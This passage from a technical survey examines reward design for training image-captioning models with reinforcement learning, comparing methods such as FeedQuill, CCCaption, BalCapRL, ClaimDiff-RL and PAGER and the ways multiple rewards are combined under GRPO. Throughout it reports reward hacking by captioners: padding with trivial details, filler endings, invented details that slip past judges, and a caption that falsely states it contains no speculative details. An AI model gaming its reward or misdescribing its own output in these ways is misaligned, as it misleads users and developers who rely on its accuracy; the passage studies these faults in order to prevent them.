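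Its remedy, Geo-RL, rewards a group of captions for covering different content. Each caption is represented by a vector that encodes its meaning, and the vectors form the edges of a parallelotope, the many-dimensional version of a parallelogram. Its volume is larger when the captions differ more in meaning. For two vectors of length 1, the area is $\sqrt{1-\cos^2\phi}$, where $\phi$ is the angle between them. Two near-duplicates with a cosine of 0.95 span an area of 0.31, while two captions with a cosine of 0.2 span 0.98. Each caption's reward depends on how much it adds to the volume spanned by the others. The paper reports richer and more complete descriptions with no loss of visual grounding.

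The argument about the KL penalty has some mathematical support. If training could find the exact optimum of the reward minus the penalty, the captioner's probabilities would be

$$p^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the starting model is 100 times more likely to write a stock caption than a particular detailed one. If training penalises KL divergence from that model with weight $\beta$, the two become equally likely only when the detailed caption's reward is higher by $\beta\ln 100$, or about $4.6\beta$. That difference is 0.046 when $\beta = 0.01$ and 0.46 when $\beta = 0.1$, which is nearly half the range of a reward between 0 and 1. A strong penalty can therefore preserve stock captions that the starting model already favours.

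Removing the penalty does not produce variety, however. The average reward is then highest when the captioner puts all its probability on the single best-scoring caption. *Better Captioning with Sequence-Level Exploration* (2020) addressed this with an objective that has two parts:

$$\alpha\sum_{y} p(y)\,\Delta(y) \;+\; (1-\alpha)\sum_{y,\,y'} p(y)\,p(y')\,d(y,y').$$

The first part is the average score $\Delta$ against a reference caption. The second is the average distance $d$ between two captions drawn from the captioner, so it rewards variety. Geo-RL has a similar goal but measures distance differently.

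Older experiments differ on whether likelihood training makes captions generic. *Aesthetic Image Captioning From Weakly-Labelled Photographs* (2019), which trained captioners on online comments about photographs, supports Geo-RL. It attributes monotonous captions to the standard likelihood loss, which concentrates probability on a few outputs, and to the many easy comments on the web, which made the problem worse. One captioner often produced "nice shot" or "I like the composition and colours" without any reward for doing so. In *Describing like humans* (2019), by contrast, the likelihood loss favoured variety, and shifting weight from it towards a CIDEr reward made captions more accurate but less diverse.

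More recent training runs allow a better test because they change only the reward. Ye and colleagues trained without a KL penalty. Their captioner still learned to write about harmony and tranquillity when they dropped the pointing rule, but did so much less when they kept it. Both versions started from the same model, so neither the penalty nor the earlier likelihood training can explain the difference. The two judge-trained captioners in *ClaimDiff-RL* also shared their starting point and training recipe with the claim-by-claim versions, whose captions stayed longer.

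CapRL used a KL penalty and still produced longer, more useful captions, so a moderate penalty evidently does not stop a captioner from adding detail when detail raises the reward.

The stock phrases probably come from likelihood training, since Hu and colleagues found similar filler before they did any reinforcement learning. A captioner that already produces these phrases will include them in some of its rollouts, and a reward that accepts them can then make them more frequent. Wang and colleagues describe a similar process in multimodal models generally. Intense optimisation pushes a model towards text patterns that score well, and its outputs often lose their variety.

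Geo-RL's improvement could be real even if its diagnosis is incomplete, since rewarding different content counteracts repetition whatever its cause. But variety across a group of captions does not guarantee that each one is detailed. Five captions could each cover a different corner of the kitchen and together span a large volume, while someone who reads only one learns about one corner. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train the same captioner four times, with the KL penalty, a rule against empty remarks, both, and neither, and compare single captions as well as groups.

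## How are rewards for several qualities built?

A captioner learns to say little if it is rewarded only for true claims, and to say as much as it can if it is rewarded only for the questions its caption answers. Several research groups have therefore scored different qualities separately and combined the scores. Each design prevents a different form of reward hacking but leaves others possible.

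### The shared recipe

1. A language model splits the caption into claims.
2. A vision-language model checks each claim against the image, which gives the caption's correctness.
3. A language model compares the caption with a list of facts worth stating, which gives its coverage. The list may come from a reference caption or take the form of questions.
4. A language model grades the prose without considering whether it is true.

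Most designs skip or change at least one step. To see what each step does, suppose a captioner describes the kitchen from the earlier sections like this: "A grey cat is asleep on a chair. A blue kettle stands on the stove. There is a socket on the wall. The room feels peaceful." The kettle is actually red.

| Claim | True of the image? | Can a person point to it? | Among the ten facts worth stating? |
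|---|---|---|---|
| There is a cat | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cat is grey | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cat is asleep | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The cat is on a chair | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A kettle is on the stove | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The kettle is blue | No | No | No, the list says red |
| There is a socket on the wall | Yes | Yes | No |
| The room feels peaceful | Nothing contradicts it | No | No |

If the judge accepts the remark about peace, seven of the eight claims pass and correctness is 0.875. Coverage is 0.5, because the caption states five of the ten facts. A language model might give the prose 0.8, since it is clear but choppy.

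### FeedQuill: the share of true claims and the number of claims

Ye, Zeng and colleagues, who also designed DCScore, used an early form of this method in FeedQuill (March 2025). They ran the checks before reinforcement learning and used the results to train two reward models, networks that score a caption for a given image.

For each image, a model writes several captions. A language model splits them into claims, and several open vision-language models answer yes or no to whether each claim is correct. The results produce two sets of caption pairs. In one set, the preferred caption has the larger share of correct claims. In the other, it simply has more claims. (The paper's appendix once speaks of "valid statements", but its description of the training counts all claims, true or false.)

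Each reward model learns from one set by minimising

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big),$$

where $y^+$ is the preferred caption, $y^-$ is the other one, and $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability. The captioner then trains on

$$r = c_p + 0.5\,c_r,$$

where $c_p$ is the score from the model trained on correctness and $c_r$ the score from the model trained on the number of claims. The weight of 0.5 doesn't mean that coverage matters half as much as correctness, because each model learns only differences between captions and the two scores may have different scales.

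The kitchen caption makes eight claims, and caption B from the earlier sections makes twelve, of which nine are true. The kitchen caption ranks higher in the correctness pairs (0.875 against 0.75), while B ranks higher in the number pairs. Rewarding the number of claims stops a model from earning a high reward by saying almost nothing, but the number is a poor substitute for coverage. When Ye, Zeng and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5-7B on $c_r$ alone, its DCScore fell from 24.5 to 10.0.

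Adding $c_p$ discourages false claims, but the captioner can still raise both models' scores by adding true but trivial details. Correctly mentioning ten more sockets and door handles, for example, would raise both the number of claims and the share that are true. Nothing checks individual claims during reinforcement learning, so the captioner can also earn reward for any text that the reward models wrongly score as an accurate caption.

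### CCCaption: questions for completeness, checks for correctness

Tang and colleagues replaced the number of claims with questions about the image. Their method, CCCaption (February 2026), adds a correctness check to the kind of question-answering reward that CapRL uses. The completeness reward is the share of questions that a reader model answers correctly from the caption:

$$R_{comp} = \frac{1}{|Q_x|}\sum_{q\in Q_x} \mathbb{1}[\text{the reader answers } q \text{ correctly}].$$

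Four vision-language models wrote the questions, about ten per image for 44,000 images, to reduce the effect of any one model's blind spots. Tang and colleagues also required the questions to be diverse, measuring diversity by the variance in similarity between pairs of questions. This measure is rough because ten questions that are equally unrelated to each other would have a variance of zero, as would ten copies of one question.

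Training samples five questions at a time and favours those that only some rollouts answer correctly. A question that every rollout answers correctly adds the same amount to every reward, so it has no effect on GRPO's advantages.

For correctness, a judge looks at the image and scores pieces of the caption:

$$R_{corr} = \frac{1}{|Q_{\hat y}|}\sum_{q\in Q_{\hat y}} M_J(x,q),$$

where $Q_{\hat y}$ is the set of pieces and $M_J$ returns a score between 0 and 1. An invented detail can now lower the reward even if no question asks about it, which closes the main loophole of question answering alone.

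Tang, Wang and colleagues print the prompts for both rewards in *Supplementary Materials for “CCCaption”*. The reader must choose A, B, C or D, so the 25% threshold for guessing calculated earlier applies to the completeness reward. Only the correctness reward discourages guesses above that threshold.

The correctness judge scores each piece of text from 1 to 5. The examples in its prompt use an image of a brown dog running on grass. "A black dog running on grass" gets 2, but "A small brown dog ran freely across the grass" gets only 1, the same as a sentence about a white cat. Unless this is a mistake, the example leads the judge to score harmless embellishment lower than a wrong colour.

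The total reward is

$$R = \alpha R_{comp} + (1-\alpha)R_{corr}, \qquad \alpha = 0.05.$$

The printed weights are 5% for completeness and 95% for correctness. If there are five questions, answering one more adds $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$ to the reward. If the judge checks five pieces, changing one from completely false to completely true adds $0.95 \times 0.2 = 0.19$.

Tang and colleagues say they set the weight low because hallucinations are sparse. This could mean that correctness scores rarely differ and need a large weight to have any effect, which fits the formula. It could also mean that a rare fault needs only a small weight, in which case the formula has the two weights swapped. The supplement's method section covers GRPO and question sampling but not the weight.

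The results weakly suggest that completeness had the larger weight. Tang and colleagues also trained one captioner on each reward alone, and on three of four scores, the captioner trained on both rewards was closer to the one trained only on completeness. However, the effect of a weight also depends on how much each reward varies between rollouts, so the results cannot confirm this.

Whatever the weights, the correctness reward uses at most five pieces of each caption. If each piece holds one claim, 25 claims in a 30-claim caption go unchecked. The reward also doesn't measure writing quality, so a disjointed list can score as well as a readable paragraph.

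### BalCapRL: visible claims, reference facts and prose

BalCapRL, which Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple published in May 2026, takes all four steps of the recipe and runs them on every rollout, without training reward models first. Its three rewards are

$$R_{prec} = \frac{|A_G \cap A_P|}{|A|}, \qquad R_{rec} = \frac{|Q|}{|O|}, \qquad R_{ling} = \frac{\text{clarity}+\text{fluency}+\text{coherency}}{3}.$$

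$A$ is the set of claims in the new caption, $A_G$ contains those that the image confirms, and $A_P$ contains those that a person could point to. $O$ is the set of claims in a reference caption by GPT-5-mini, and $Q$ contains those that the new caption states or reasonably implies. Each of the three language grades lies between 0 and 1.

For the kitchen caption, $R_{prec}$ is 6 out of 8, or 0.75, because the remark about peace now fails along with the blue kettle. $R_{rec}$ is 0.5. If the grades are 0.9 for clarity, 0.8 for fluency and 0.7 for coherency, $R_{ling}$ is 0.8. Training normalises the three rewards and then combines them. The linguistic reward drops to zero when the caption's length differs too much from the reference's.

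As in b-CapScore, mentioning the socket no longer adds to coverage, which removes the easiest way to score highly for detail under FeedQuill. The linguistic grade discourages disconnected lists, which a reward for precision and recall alone would not penalize.

The drawback of the pointing rule is that it penalizes true inferences. If steam is rising from the kettle, "Someone was here a moment ago" is a sensible inference, but adding it lowers $R_{prec}$ from 0.75 to 0.67, the same drop as for mentioning a dog that isn't in the image.

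### Rewards from the differences between captions

*ClaimDiff-RL* checks only the claims on which the captioner's text differs from a reference caption by Gemini 3 Pro. The reference is not assumed to be correct. The judge lists the differences, then looks at the image to decide whether the new caption is right, the reference is right, both are wrong or both are acceptable. For each difference, it also records the type and severity of any error on either side.

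Suppose the judge finds four differences in the kitchen and the three severity levels have weights of 1, 2 and 3. These weights are invented for the example.

| Difference (new caption / reference) | Error in the new caption | Error in the reference |
|---|---|---|
| Kettle: blue / red | Wrong colour, 3 | None |
| Clock: not mentioned / ten past four | Omission, 2 | None |
| Socket: mentioned / not mentioned | None | Omission, 1 |
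| Cat: asleep / awake | None | Wrong action, 3 |

The weighted errors are $E_A = 5$ for the new caption and $E_B = 4$ for the reference. With $D$ differences and a maximum weight of $W$, the project's two alternative rewards are

$$R_{rel} = \frac12 - \frac12\,\text{clamp}\!\left(\frac{E_A - E_B}{W D},\,-1,\,1\right), \qquad R_{actor} = 1 - \frac{E_A}{W D}.$$

The clamp keeps the fraction between −1 and 1. Here the relative reward, $R_{rel}$, is 0.46, just below 0.5, the value for a caption that matches the reference in quality. The actor-only reward, $R_{actor}$, leaves out the reference's errors and is 0.58.

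All rollouts for an image share the same reference, but its errors don't cancel out when GRPO compares the rollouts, because $E_B$ includes only errors that appear in the list of differences. A caption that mentions the socket can add an omission to the reference's total, which raises the caption's relative reward. This helps explain why the relative reward encourages detail more strongly than the actor-only reward.

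The severity weights determine when guessing a detail is better than omitting it. If an omission has a weight of 2 and a wrong colour has a weight of 3, naming the kettle's colour lowers the expected error when the captioner assigns that colour a probability above one third. If an omission had a weight of only 1, the probability would have to be above two thirds.

Two further rules close specific loopholes. When the judge finds no differences, the caption gets a fixed neutral reward, because full marks would favour short captions that give the judge little to compare. The other rule is the hedging penalty described earlier, which multiplies the reward by

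$$\exp\!\big(-c\,\max(0,\,n_{amb}-n_{free})\big),$$

where $n_{amb}$ is the number of hedges, $n_{free}$ is the free allowance, and $c$ sets the strength of the penalty.

The formulas can still reward padding. Suppose the kitchen caption gained four true but trivial details that the reference lacks, and the judge listed each as a difference without an error in the new caption. $D$ would rise from 4 to 8 and $R_{actor}$ from 0.58 to 0.79, even though the caption would still include the blue kettle. The judge treats repetition as an error, but these details would not count as repetition because they are new.

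Errors that both captions share are harder to catch, because the judge starts from the differences between the texts. If both wrongly call the kettle blue, there is no difference to check. The risk is considerable in the main experiments because the captioner was first trained to imitate captions by Gemini 3 Pro, which also wrote the references.

SC-Captioner, a method from August 2025, also compares texts, but it rewards a captioner for correcting itself. As *ClaimDiff-RL* describes it, a parser breaks captions into objects, attributes and relations, and the reward depends on what the captioner adds and removes when it revises. If the cat in an image is grey and the captioner changes "black" to "grey", it has removed a wrong attribute and added a right one. *ClaimDiff-RL* objects that a fixed set of categories can miss lettering, style, lighting and layout. Any reward for improvement also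 has to prevent the captioner from writing a poor first draft so that it has more to correct.

RubiCap (Hu et al., March 2026) uses a rubric written for each image, which is a list of criteria that the judge applies to a caption. For the kitchen, the criteria might be that the caption gives the kettle's colour correctly and says that the cat is asleep. Specific criteria leave the judge less freedom than a general instruction to reward detail, so the judge is less likely to miss omissions. But the rubric covers only what its writer thought to include, and an invented detail doesn't lower the reward unless a criterion covers it.

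### PAGER: where in the caption the faults occur

All these designs treat a caption as an unordered set of claims. Hu and colleagues studied where faults occur in long captions before designing a reward. Their training method, PAGER (October 2026), has a separate reward or penalty for each fault they found.

The diagnosis starts with a detailed human caption, which a language model splits into claims. Claims about details of appearance get a weight of 2, those about actions and relations between things get 1.5, and those about objects and the overall scene get 1. A text-only judge then marks each claim as supported, contradicted or missing in the generated caption, and quotes the words it relied on. A program finds the sentence that contains those words and divides the caption into quarters by sentence count.

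A sentence is supported if it matches at least one reference claim, contradicted if it conflicts with at least one and matches none, and generic if it does neither. In the kitchen caption, "A blue kettle stands on the stove" counts as supported because the kettle is on the stove, even though the colour is wrong. Mixed sentences like this are rare (187 out of 11,714 in a check), and counting them as contradicted barely changed the results. The true sentence about the socket counts as generic because the reference does not mention the socket.

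Across the six captioners, contradictions peaked in the middle of the caption and generic text peaked in the last quarter. The share of supported text fell from 53% in the first quarter to 33% in the last. But in three of the six models, contradictions were less common in the last quarter than in the first, so those models often ended with vague statements instead of false ones. Generic text also rose in captions from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, by 13 and 12 percentage points.

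The human captions showed neither pattern, but this comparison is nearly circular because Hu and colleagues checked each caption against claims taken from the same text. Their checks against the images are more informative. Two volunteers examined 150 contradicted sentences and found that 139 did conflict with the image. They also examined about 100 generic closing sentences by Qwen3-VL-4B and classed 88% as filler, 8% as correct details that the reference lacked, and 4% as wrong.

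PAGER adds up four terms, where $W$ is the total weight of the reference claims:

$$R_{cov} = \frac{1}{W}\Big(\sum_{\text{supported}} w_i - 0.5\sum_{\text{contradicted}} w_i\Big)$$

$$R_{mid} = \frac{0.3}{W}\sum_{\text{supported details in the middle half}} w_i$$

$$R_{tail} = -0.2 \times \text{share of generic sentences in the last quarter}$$

$$R_{len} = -0.05\,\log(1 + \text{characters over the budget})$$

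In $R_{mid}$, "details" are claims about appearance, actions and relations. Hu and colleagues added the length budget because rewarding coverage alone had led the captioner to repeat or reword details with high weights. A fixed budget cut too much from captions of complex images, so they set it to 512 characters plus 100 for each reference claim.

Suppose the ten kitchen facts have a total weight of 16. The caption supports claims with a weight of 7.5 and contradicts one with a weight of 2, so $R_{cov}$ is $(7.5 - 1)/16 = 0.41$. The kettle's position, in the second quarter, adds 0.03. The remark about peace fills the last quarter and subtracts 0.2, leaving a total of 0.23. Deleting that remark would raise the reward to 0.43, almost as much as correcting the kettle's colour, which would raise it to 0.46.

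Hu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO on about 298,000 images. They compared the resulting model with a supervised captioner, a CapRL captioner of the same size and several altered versions of PAGER. In the table, "extra contradictions" is the share of contradicted sentences in the middle half minus the share in the opening quarter.

| Captioner | Extra contradictions in the middle (points) | Last quarter: supported | Last quarter: contradicted | Last quarter: generic |
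|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 9.6 | 29.0% | 29.8% | 41.2% |
| Supervised training | 9.1 | 29.6% | 26.7% | 43.7% |
| CapRL | 12.5 | 39.5% | 28.3% | 32.2% |
| PAGER | 3.6 | 43.6% | 23.5% | 32.9% |
| PAGER without $R_{mid}$ | 10.3 | 41.8% | 24.1% | 34.1% |
| PAGER without $R_{tail}$ | 3.9 | 37.4% | 24.8% | 37.8% |
| PAGER without $R_{len}$ | 4.7 | 40.8% | 25.2% | 34.0% |
| One checklist score for the whole caption | 5.8 | 42.1% | 24.4% | 33.5% |
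| Reward that rises steadily with position | 3.7 | 40.2% | 29.1% | 30.7% |

The altered versions are the best evidence that the separate terms work as intended. Without $R_{mid}$, the peak in the middle returns, while removing $R_{tail}$ mainly affects the ending. A reward that rises steadily towards the end reduces generic text more than PAGER does, but it raises contradictions in the last quarter almost back to the starting model's level, apparently because the captioner replaces some of its filler with false details.

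With PAGER, the share of contradicted sentences in the middle half of captions fell from about 42% to 35%, which flattens the peak there but still leaves many errors. CapRL's endings are about as specific as PAGER's, which suggests that rewarding answers to questions already discourages filler, though it doesn't prevent false details in the middle.

PAGER's results for whole captions are mixed. Its training increased average caption length on the ImageInWords images from 257 to 412 tokens, compared with 475 for CapRL. It also raised the F1 version of DCScore from 50.7 to 52.6, but CapRL reached 55.2. In pairwise comparisons by a judge model, PAGER beat the starting model 133 to 6 and CapRL 89 to 8, not counting ties. Most comparisons were ties if the judge compared all 400 images.

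Five volunteers also ranked captions by PAGER, CapRL and the supervised captioner for 100 images without knowing which system wrote which caption. They put PAGER first in 389 of 500 rankings, CapRL in 91 and the supervised captioner in 20. The volunteers were friends and acquaintances of the research team. In some of their comments, they mentioned formulaic phrasing in PAGER's captions.

The method also worked on 8B and 32B models in shorter runs of 100 steps, which cut the extra contradictions in the middle from 10 and 11 points to about 4. But 100 steps of PAGER on top of the CapRL captioner lowered its figure only from 12.5 to 12.1. A captioner that has already learned to add doubtful details may need longer training to stop adding them.

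PAGER's reward still allows some guessing. The penalty for a contradiction is half the reward for a supported claim, so stating a fact from the reference list raises the expected reward when the captioner's confidence in it is above one third. For details in the middle half, the bonus lowers this threshold to about 28%.

Invented details that the reference doesn't mention are a more serious gap, because the judges in training never see the image. If the captioner replaces "The room feels peaceful" with "A brass lamp hangs above the table", and the reference doesn't mention a lamp, the new sentence contradicts no claim and is specific enough to avoid the penalty for generic text. The contradiction penalty, which Hu and colleagues argue deters fabrication, applies only when an invented detail conflicts with something in the reference.

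Their check of unmatched closing sentences found little sign that the captioner exploited this gap. Volunteers classed 5% of these sentences from PAGER as wrong, compared with 4% from the starting model. The check leaves out sentences that combine a supported claim with an invented one. In a printed example, PAGER correctly reads the name on an arcade machine but adds cartoonish dinosaurs to the artwork, while the human caption describes an orange kangaroo. PAGER's caption ends with a statement that it contains no speculative details.

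## How are several rewards combined into one training signal?

FeedQuill, CCCaption, BalCapRL and PAGER give each caption several scores, but GRPO needs a single advantage for each caption. How developers merge the scores can change which caption the update favours, even if the judges and their instructions stay the same.

### Plain averages and harmonic means

The simplest method is to average the scores. The kitchen captions from earlier show what this does:

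| Caption | Correctness | Coverage | Plain average | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (one safe sentence) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| B (paragraph with some errors) | 0.75 | 0.8 | 0.775 | 0.77 |
| C (page-long inventory) | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.80 | 0.75 |

The plain average ranks C first despite its twelve false claims, because a point of coverage makes up for a lost point of correctness. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two scores and ranks B first. A weighted average also ranks B first if correctness gets between about 57% and 62% of the weight. C ranks first if correctness gets less than that, and A does if it gets more.

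The two averages also set different thresholds for doubtful claims. Suppose a caption makes $n$ claims, of which $t$ each match a different one of the $m$ facts worth stating, and the others are false. Correctness is then $t/n$, coverage is $t/m$, and their harmonic mean is

$$F = \frac{2t}{n+m}.$$

If the captioner adds a claim that has probability $p$ of matching a new fact, the expected score becomes $2(t+p)/(n+m+1)$. This is higher than $F$ when

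$$p > \frac{t}{n+m} = \frac{F}{2}.$$

If eight of twelve claims match and there are ten facts, $F$ is 0.73, and adding a claim raises the expected $F$ when its chance of matching is above 36%. This threshold is half of $F$, and $F$ cannot exceed 1, so the threshold never exceeds 50%. Even the harmonic mean can therefore reward a claim that is more likely to be false than true.

The same steps for the plain average give a threshold of

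$$p > \frac{t}{n}\cdot\frac{m}{n+m+1},$$

or 29% for this caption. If the caption had 24 claims and only nine matches, the threshold would be 26% under the harmonic mean and 11% under the plain average. The plain average thus does less to stop a captioner that has already started padding.

Training rewards still tend to be weighted sums. Ye and colleagues use a harmonic mean for their test, b-CapScore, but a weighted sum for training.

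### Adding before or after normalisation

With several rewards, the usual method is to add them up before GRPO normalises the total within the group. If rollout $i$ has rewards $r_{i,1}, \dots, r_{i,K}$ with weights $w_k$, then

$$s_i = \sum_k w_k r_{i,k}, \qquad A_i^{\text{GRPO}} = \frac{s_i - \text{mean}(s)}{\text{std}(s)}.$$

Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, reversed the order. Their method normalises each reward separately within the group, adds up the results, and then normalises the totals over the whole training batch:

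$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{i,k} - \mu_k}{\sigma_k}, \qquad \hat A_i = \frac{A_i - \mu_{\text{batch}}}{\sigma_{\text{batch}} + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the mean and standard deviation of reward $k$ within the group, and $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. The batch step keeps the advantages from growing as developers add rewards. Without it, some training runs failed to converge. An earlier method, *MO-GRPO* (2025), also adjusted each reward's weight according to its variance.

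An example with two rollouts and two rewards, each 0 or 1, illustrates the case for decoupling. Suppose one rollout earns neither reward. If the other earns one, GRPO gives the pair advantages of −0.71 and +0.71. If the other earns both, GRPO gives the same advantages, although the difference in quality is larger. Decoupled normalisation gives −1.41 and +1.41 when the other rollout earns both, so the larger difference produces a larger update.

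Captioning rewards can take many values between 0 and 1. Ye and colleagues apply the same formulas to such continuous rewards under the name c-GDPO. They illustrate the difference with a group of three rollouts, two of which have fixed rewards of (0.20, 0.85) and (0.82, 0.18). We can treat the first number as correctness and the second as coverage, weighted equally. The third rollout could be accurate but incomplete, at (0.9, 0.3), or complete but inaccurate, at (0.3, 0.9).

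| Rollout | Sum | GRPO, either case | Decoupled, third is (0.9, 0.3) | Decoupled, third is (0.3, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.20, 0.85) | 1.05 | −0.39 | −0.01 | −0.25 |
| (0.82, 0.18) | 1.00 | −0.98 | −0.33 | −0.01 |
| Third rollout | 1.20 | +1.37 | +0.34 | +0.27 |

GRPO gives the third rollout the same advantage in both cases because its rewards add up to 1.20 either way. Decoupling gives it an advantage of 0.34 in one case and 0.27 in the other. These values are smaller than 1.37, but they are from before batch normalisation, so the final update isn't necessarily weaker.

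In the last column, decoupling also reverses the order of the two fixed rollouts, ranking the accurate one above the complete one even though the accurate one has the lower sum. This happens because correctness varies slightly less than coverage in that group, so dividing each reward by its spread gives each point of correctness more weight.

A better argument for decoupling is that it helps when rewards conflict within a group, as they do here. All three sums lie between 1.00 and 1.20, so their standard deviation is only 0.085, and GRPO divides by this small number. *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) points out that conflicting rewards can shrink the denominator and turn noise into large advantages. With decoupling, the opposing advantages largely cancel. Batch normalisation then divides every group's advantages by the same number, so this group still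 has less influence than one in which a single caption is best on every reward. Such conflicts are probably common in captioning, where longer captions tend to gain coverage and lose correctness.

### What the BalCapRL proposition proves

In a proposition supporting c-GDPO, Ye and colleagues state that when GRPO adds the rewards before normalising, and the other rollouts stay fixed, a rollout's advantage depends only on the weighted sum of its own rewards. Combinations of rewards with the same sum therefore get the same advantage. With decoupled normalisation, they generally get different advantages.

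The proof is short. Once the other rollouts are fixed, the group's mean and standard deviation depend only on $s_1$, the sum for the rollout in question. So does its advantage, which can be written as $f(s_1)$. Under decoupling, each reward passes through its own function before the addition:

$$A_1 = \sum_k w_k f_k(r_{1,k}).$$

The functions $f_k$ are usually nonlinear and different from each other, so lowering correctness by 0.1 and raising coverage by 0.1 generally changes the total.

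The proposition proves that the two methods differ, but not that decoupling is better, because it doesn't show that the preference decoupling introduces is the one the developer wanted. A developer who sums correctness and coverage with equal weights has declared captions scoring (0.9, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.9) equally good, and GRPO treats them that way. A developer who prefers one of these captions can change the weights. One who prefers balanced captions can use a different formula, such as the harmonic mean, which scores these two equally but ranks both below a caption at (0.6, 0.6).

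Decoupling also reduces several rewards to one number, so for most captions, other combinations of rewards would give the same total. With two rewards, the combinations treated as equal lie on a straight line under GRPO and generally on a curve under decoupling.

An example in the *GDPO* paper has a similar problem. Three rollouts score (1, 1, 0) on one reward and (0, 0, 1) on the other. Each rollout's rewards sum to 1, so GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero. Liu and colleagues write that decoupling would give non-zero advantages. The separate advantages are non-zero, at about 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58 and 1.15 for the second, but with equal weights they cancel out, and every rollout's total is zero.

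The paper also counts the distinct advantages each method can produce. Decoupling produces many more when the rewards are 0 or 1, but this count matters much less for captions, because continuous rewards seldom have exactly equal sums.

### What should a weight mean?

In the decoupled formula, a one-point increase in reward $k$ contributes $w_k/\sigma_k$, ignoring its effect on the group's spread. This contribution varies between images with how much the captions in the group differ on that reward. If coverage has a spread of 0.20 and the linguistic grade has a spread of 0.02, then with equal weights, a difference of 0.02 in the grade counts as much as a difference of 0.20 in coverage.

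*Preference-Conditioned Group-Relative Policy Optimization for Terminally Constrained Multi-Objective Control* (2026) proves that, in control problems, adding the objectives before normalising preserves the intended trade-off between them, while normalising each one first generally distorts it when their scales differ. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) instead favours normalising the advantages before combining them, so that the weights apply directly to the normalised advantages and no shared denominator links the rewards.

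The two papers use weights differently. If a weight is an exchange rate, such as one point of correctness for one point of coverage, the rewards should be added before they are normalised. If a weight is a reward's share of influence on the update, each reward should be normalised before they are added, because otherwise the reward with the largest spread dominates the sum. An exchange rate makes sense for correctness and coverage, which are both shares of a list of claims, but less sense for a language model's grade from 1 to 10, where the size of a point is arbitrary.

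Normalising a reward that barely varies can amplify noise enough for a stray mark from the judge to outweigh a real difference in coverage. Suppose seven of eight rollouts get the same linguistic grade and the eighth gets one extra mark for fluency. The eighth rollout's normalised advantage for linguistic quality is $\sqrt{7}$, or 2.65, however small the difference. If the eight coverage scores are evenly spaced, the rollout with the best coverage gets an advantage of only 1.53.

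*RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that dividing by a small spread raises the minimum noise in GRPO's updates. Adding the rewards before dividing has the same problem when the sums are close together, but a reward that barely varies has little effect if the others vary substantially. Decoupling divides each reward by its own spread, so the problem can arise with any reward that barely varies, even if the others vary substantially.

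Nor does decoupling guarantee that equal weights give equal influence. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (2026) shows that rewards that tend to rise together reinforce each other. If $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between rewards $j$ and $k$ within a group, the covariance between the combined advantage and reward $k$'s own advantage is

$$w_k + \sum_{j\neq k} w_j\,\rho_{jk}.$$

Suppose short captions tend to be more accurate and better written. Correctness and linguistic quality might then correlate at 0.6 with each other and each at −0.6 with coverage. If all three weights are 1, the formula gives 1.0 for correctness, 1.0 for linguistic quality and −0.2 for coverage. The update would then tend to favour captions with slightly lower coverage, even though coverage has the same weight as the other rewards. These correlations are invented, but the pattern is plausible for a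 captioner that starts writing less.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) objects more generally that decoupling still weights rewards implicitly, so conflicting rewards can interfere with each other's updates.

### Experiments with decoupled normalisation

Liu and colleagues compared the two methods on language models that called software tools, solved mathematical problems and wrote code. In tool calling, the models received rewards for making correct calls and for using the required output format. The tool-calling results are averages over five training runs. In mathematics, the models received rewards for correct answers and for keeping responses to at most 4,000 tokens. The table shows the mathematics results for AIME, a set of competition problems.

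| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5-3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Responses over the limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
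| | Responses over the limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| AIME, Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Responses over the limit | 2.5% | 0.1% |

The paper's results include some exceptions to its claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO. Across three models and five sets of mathematical problems, GDPO had fewer overlong responses in all 15 comparisons. It was more accurate in ten, GRPO was more accurate in four, and they tied in one. On coding tasks with two rewards, GDPO passed more tests on all four benchmarks but had slightly more overlong responses on two. With a third reward for code that runs without errors, the pass rates were almost equal, but GDPO's programs had fewer errors and fewer of its responses were overlong.

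A simpler change, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, failed. The tool-calling model reached an average accuracy of 29.3%, but none of its outputs had the correct format.

Changing the weights often had little effect under either method. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong responses barely changed, because the length limit was much easier to learn than the mathematics. Giving the length reward only to correct answers worked better. With GDPO, this raised the 7B model's accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, but the share of overlong responses also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%.

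Later tests of decoupling disagree. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports a controlled comparison on a small language model. Accuracy stayed at its peak when the rewards were normalised separately, but peaked early and then declined when they were combined before normalisation. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), none of four decoupled variants beat a single reward that gave credit for secondary qualities only when the answer was correct. Its evidence is weaker because it comes from summarised training logs, and one of the four runs ran out of memory.

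The main evidence from captioning is a run in which Ye and colleagues removed decoupling from BalCapRL and kept its three rewards equally weighted.

| Captioner | DCScore | CaptionQA | CapArena | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | 70.0 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | 67.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
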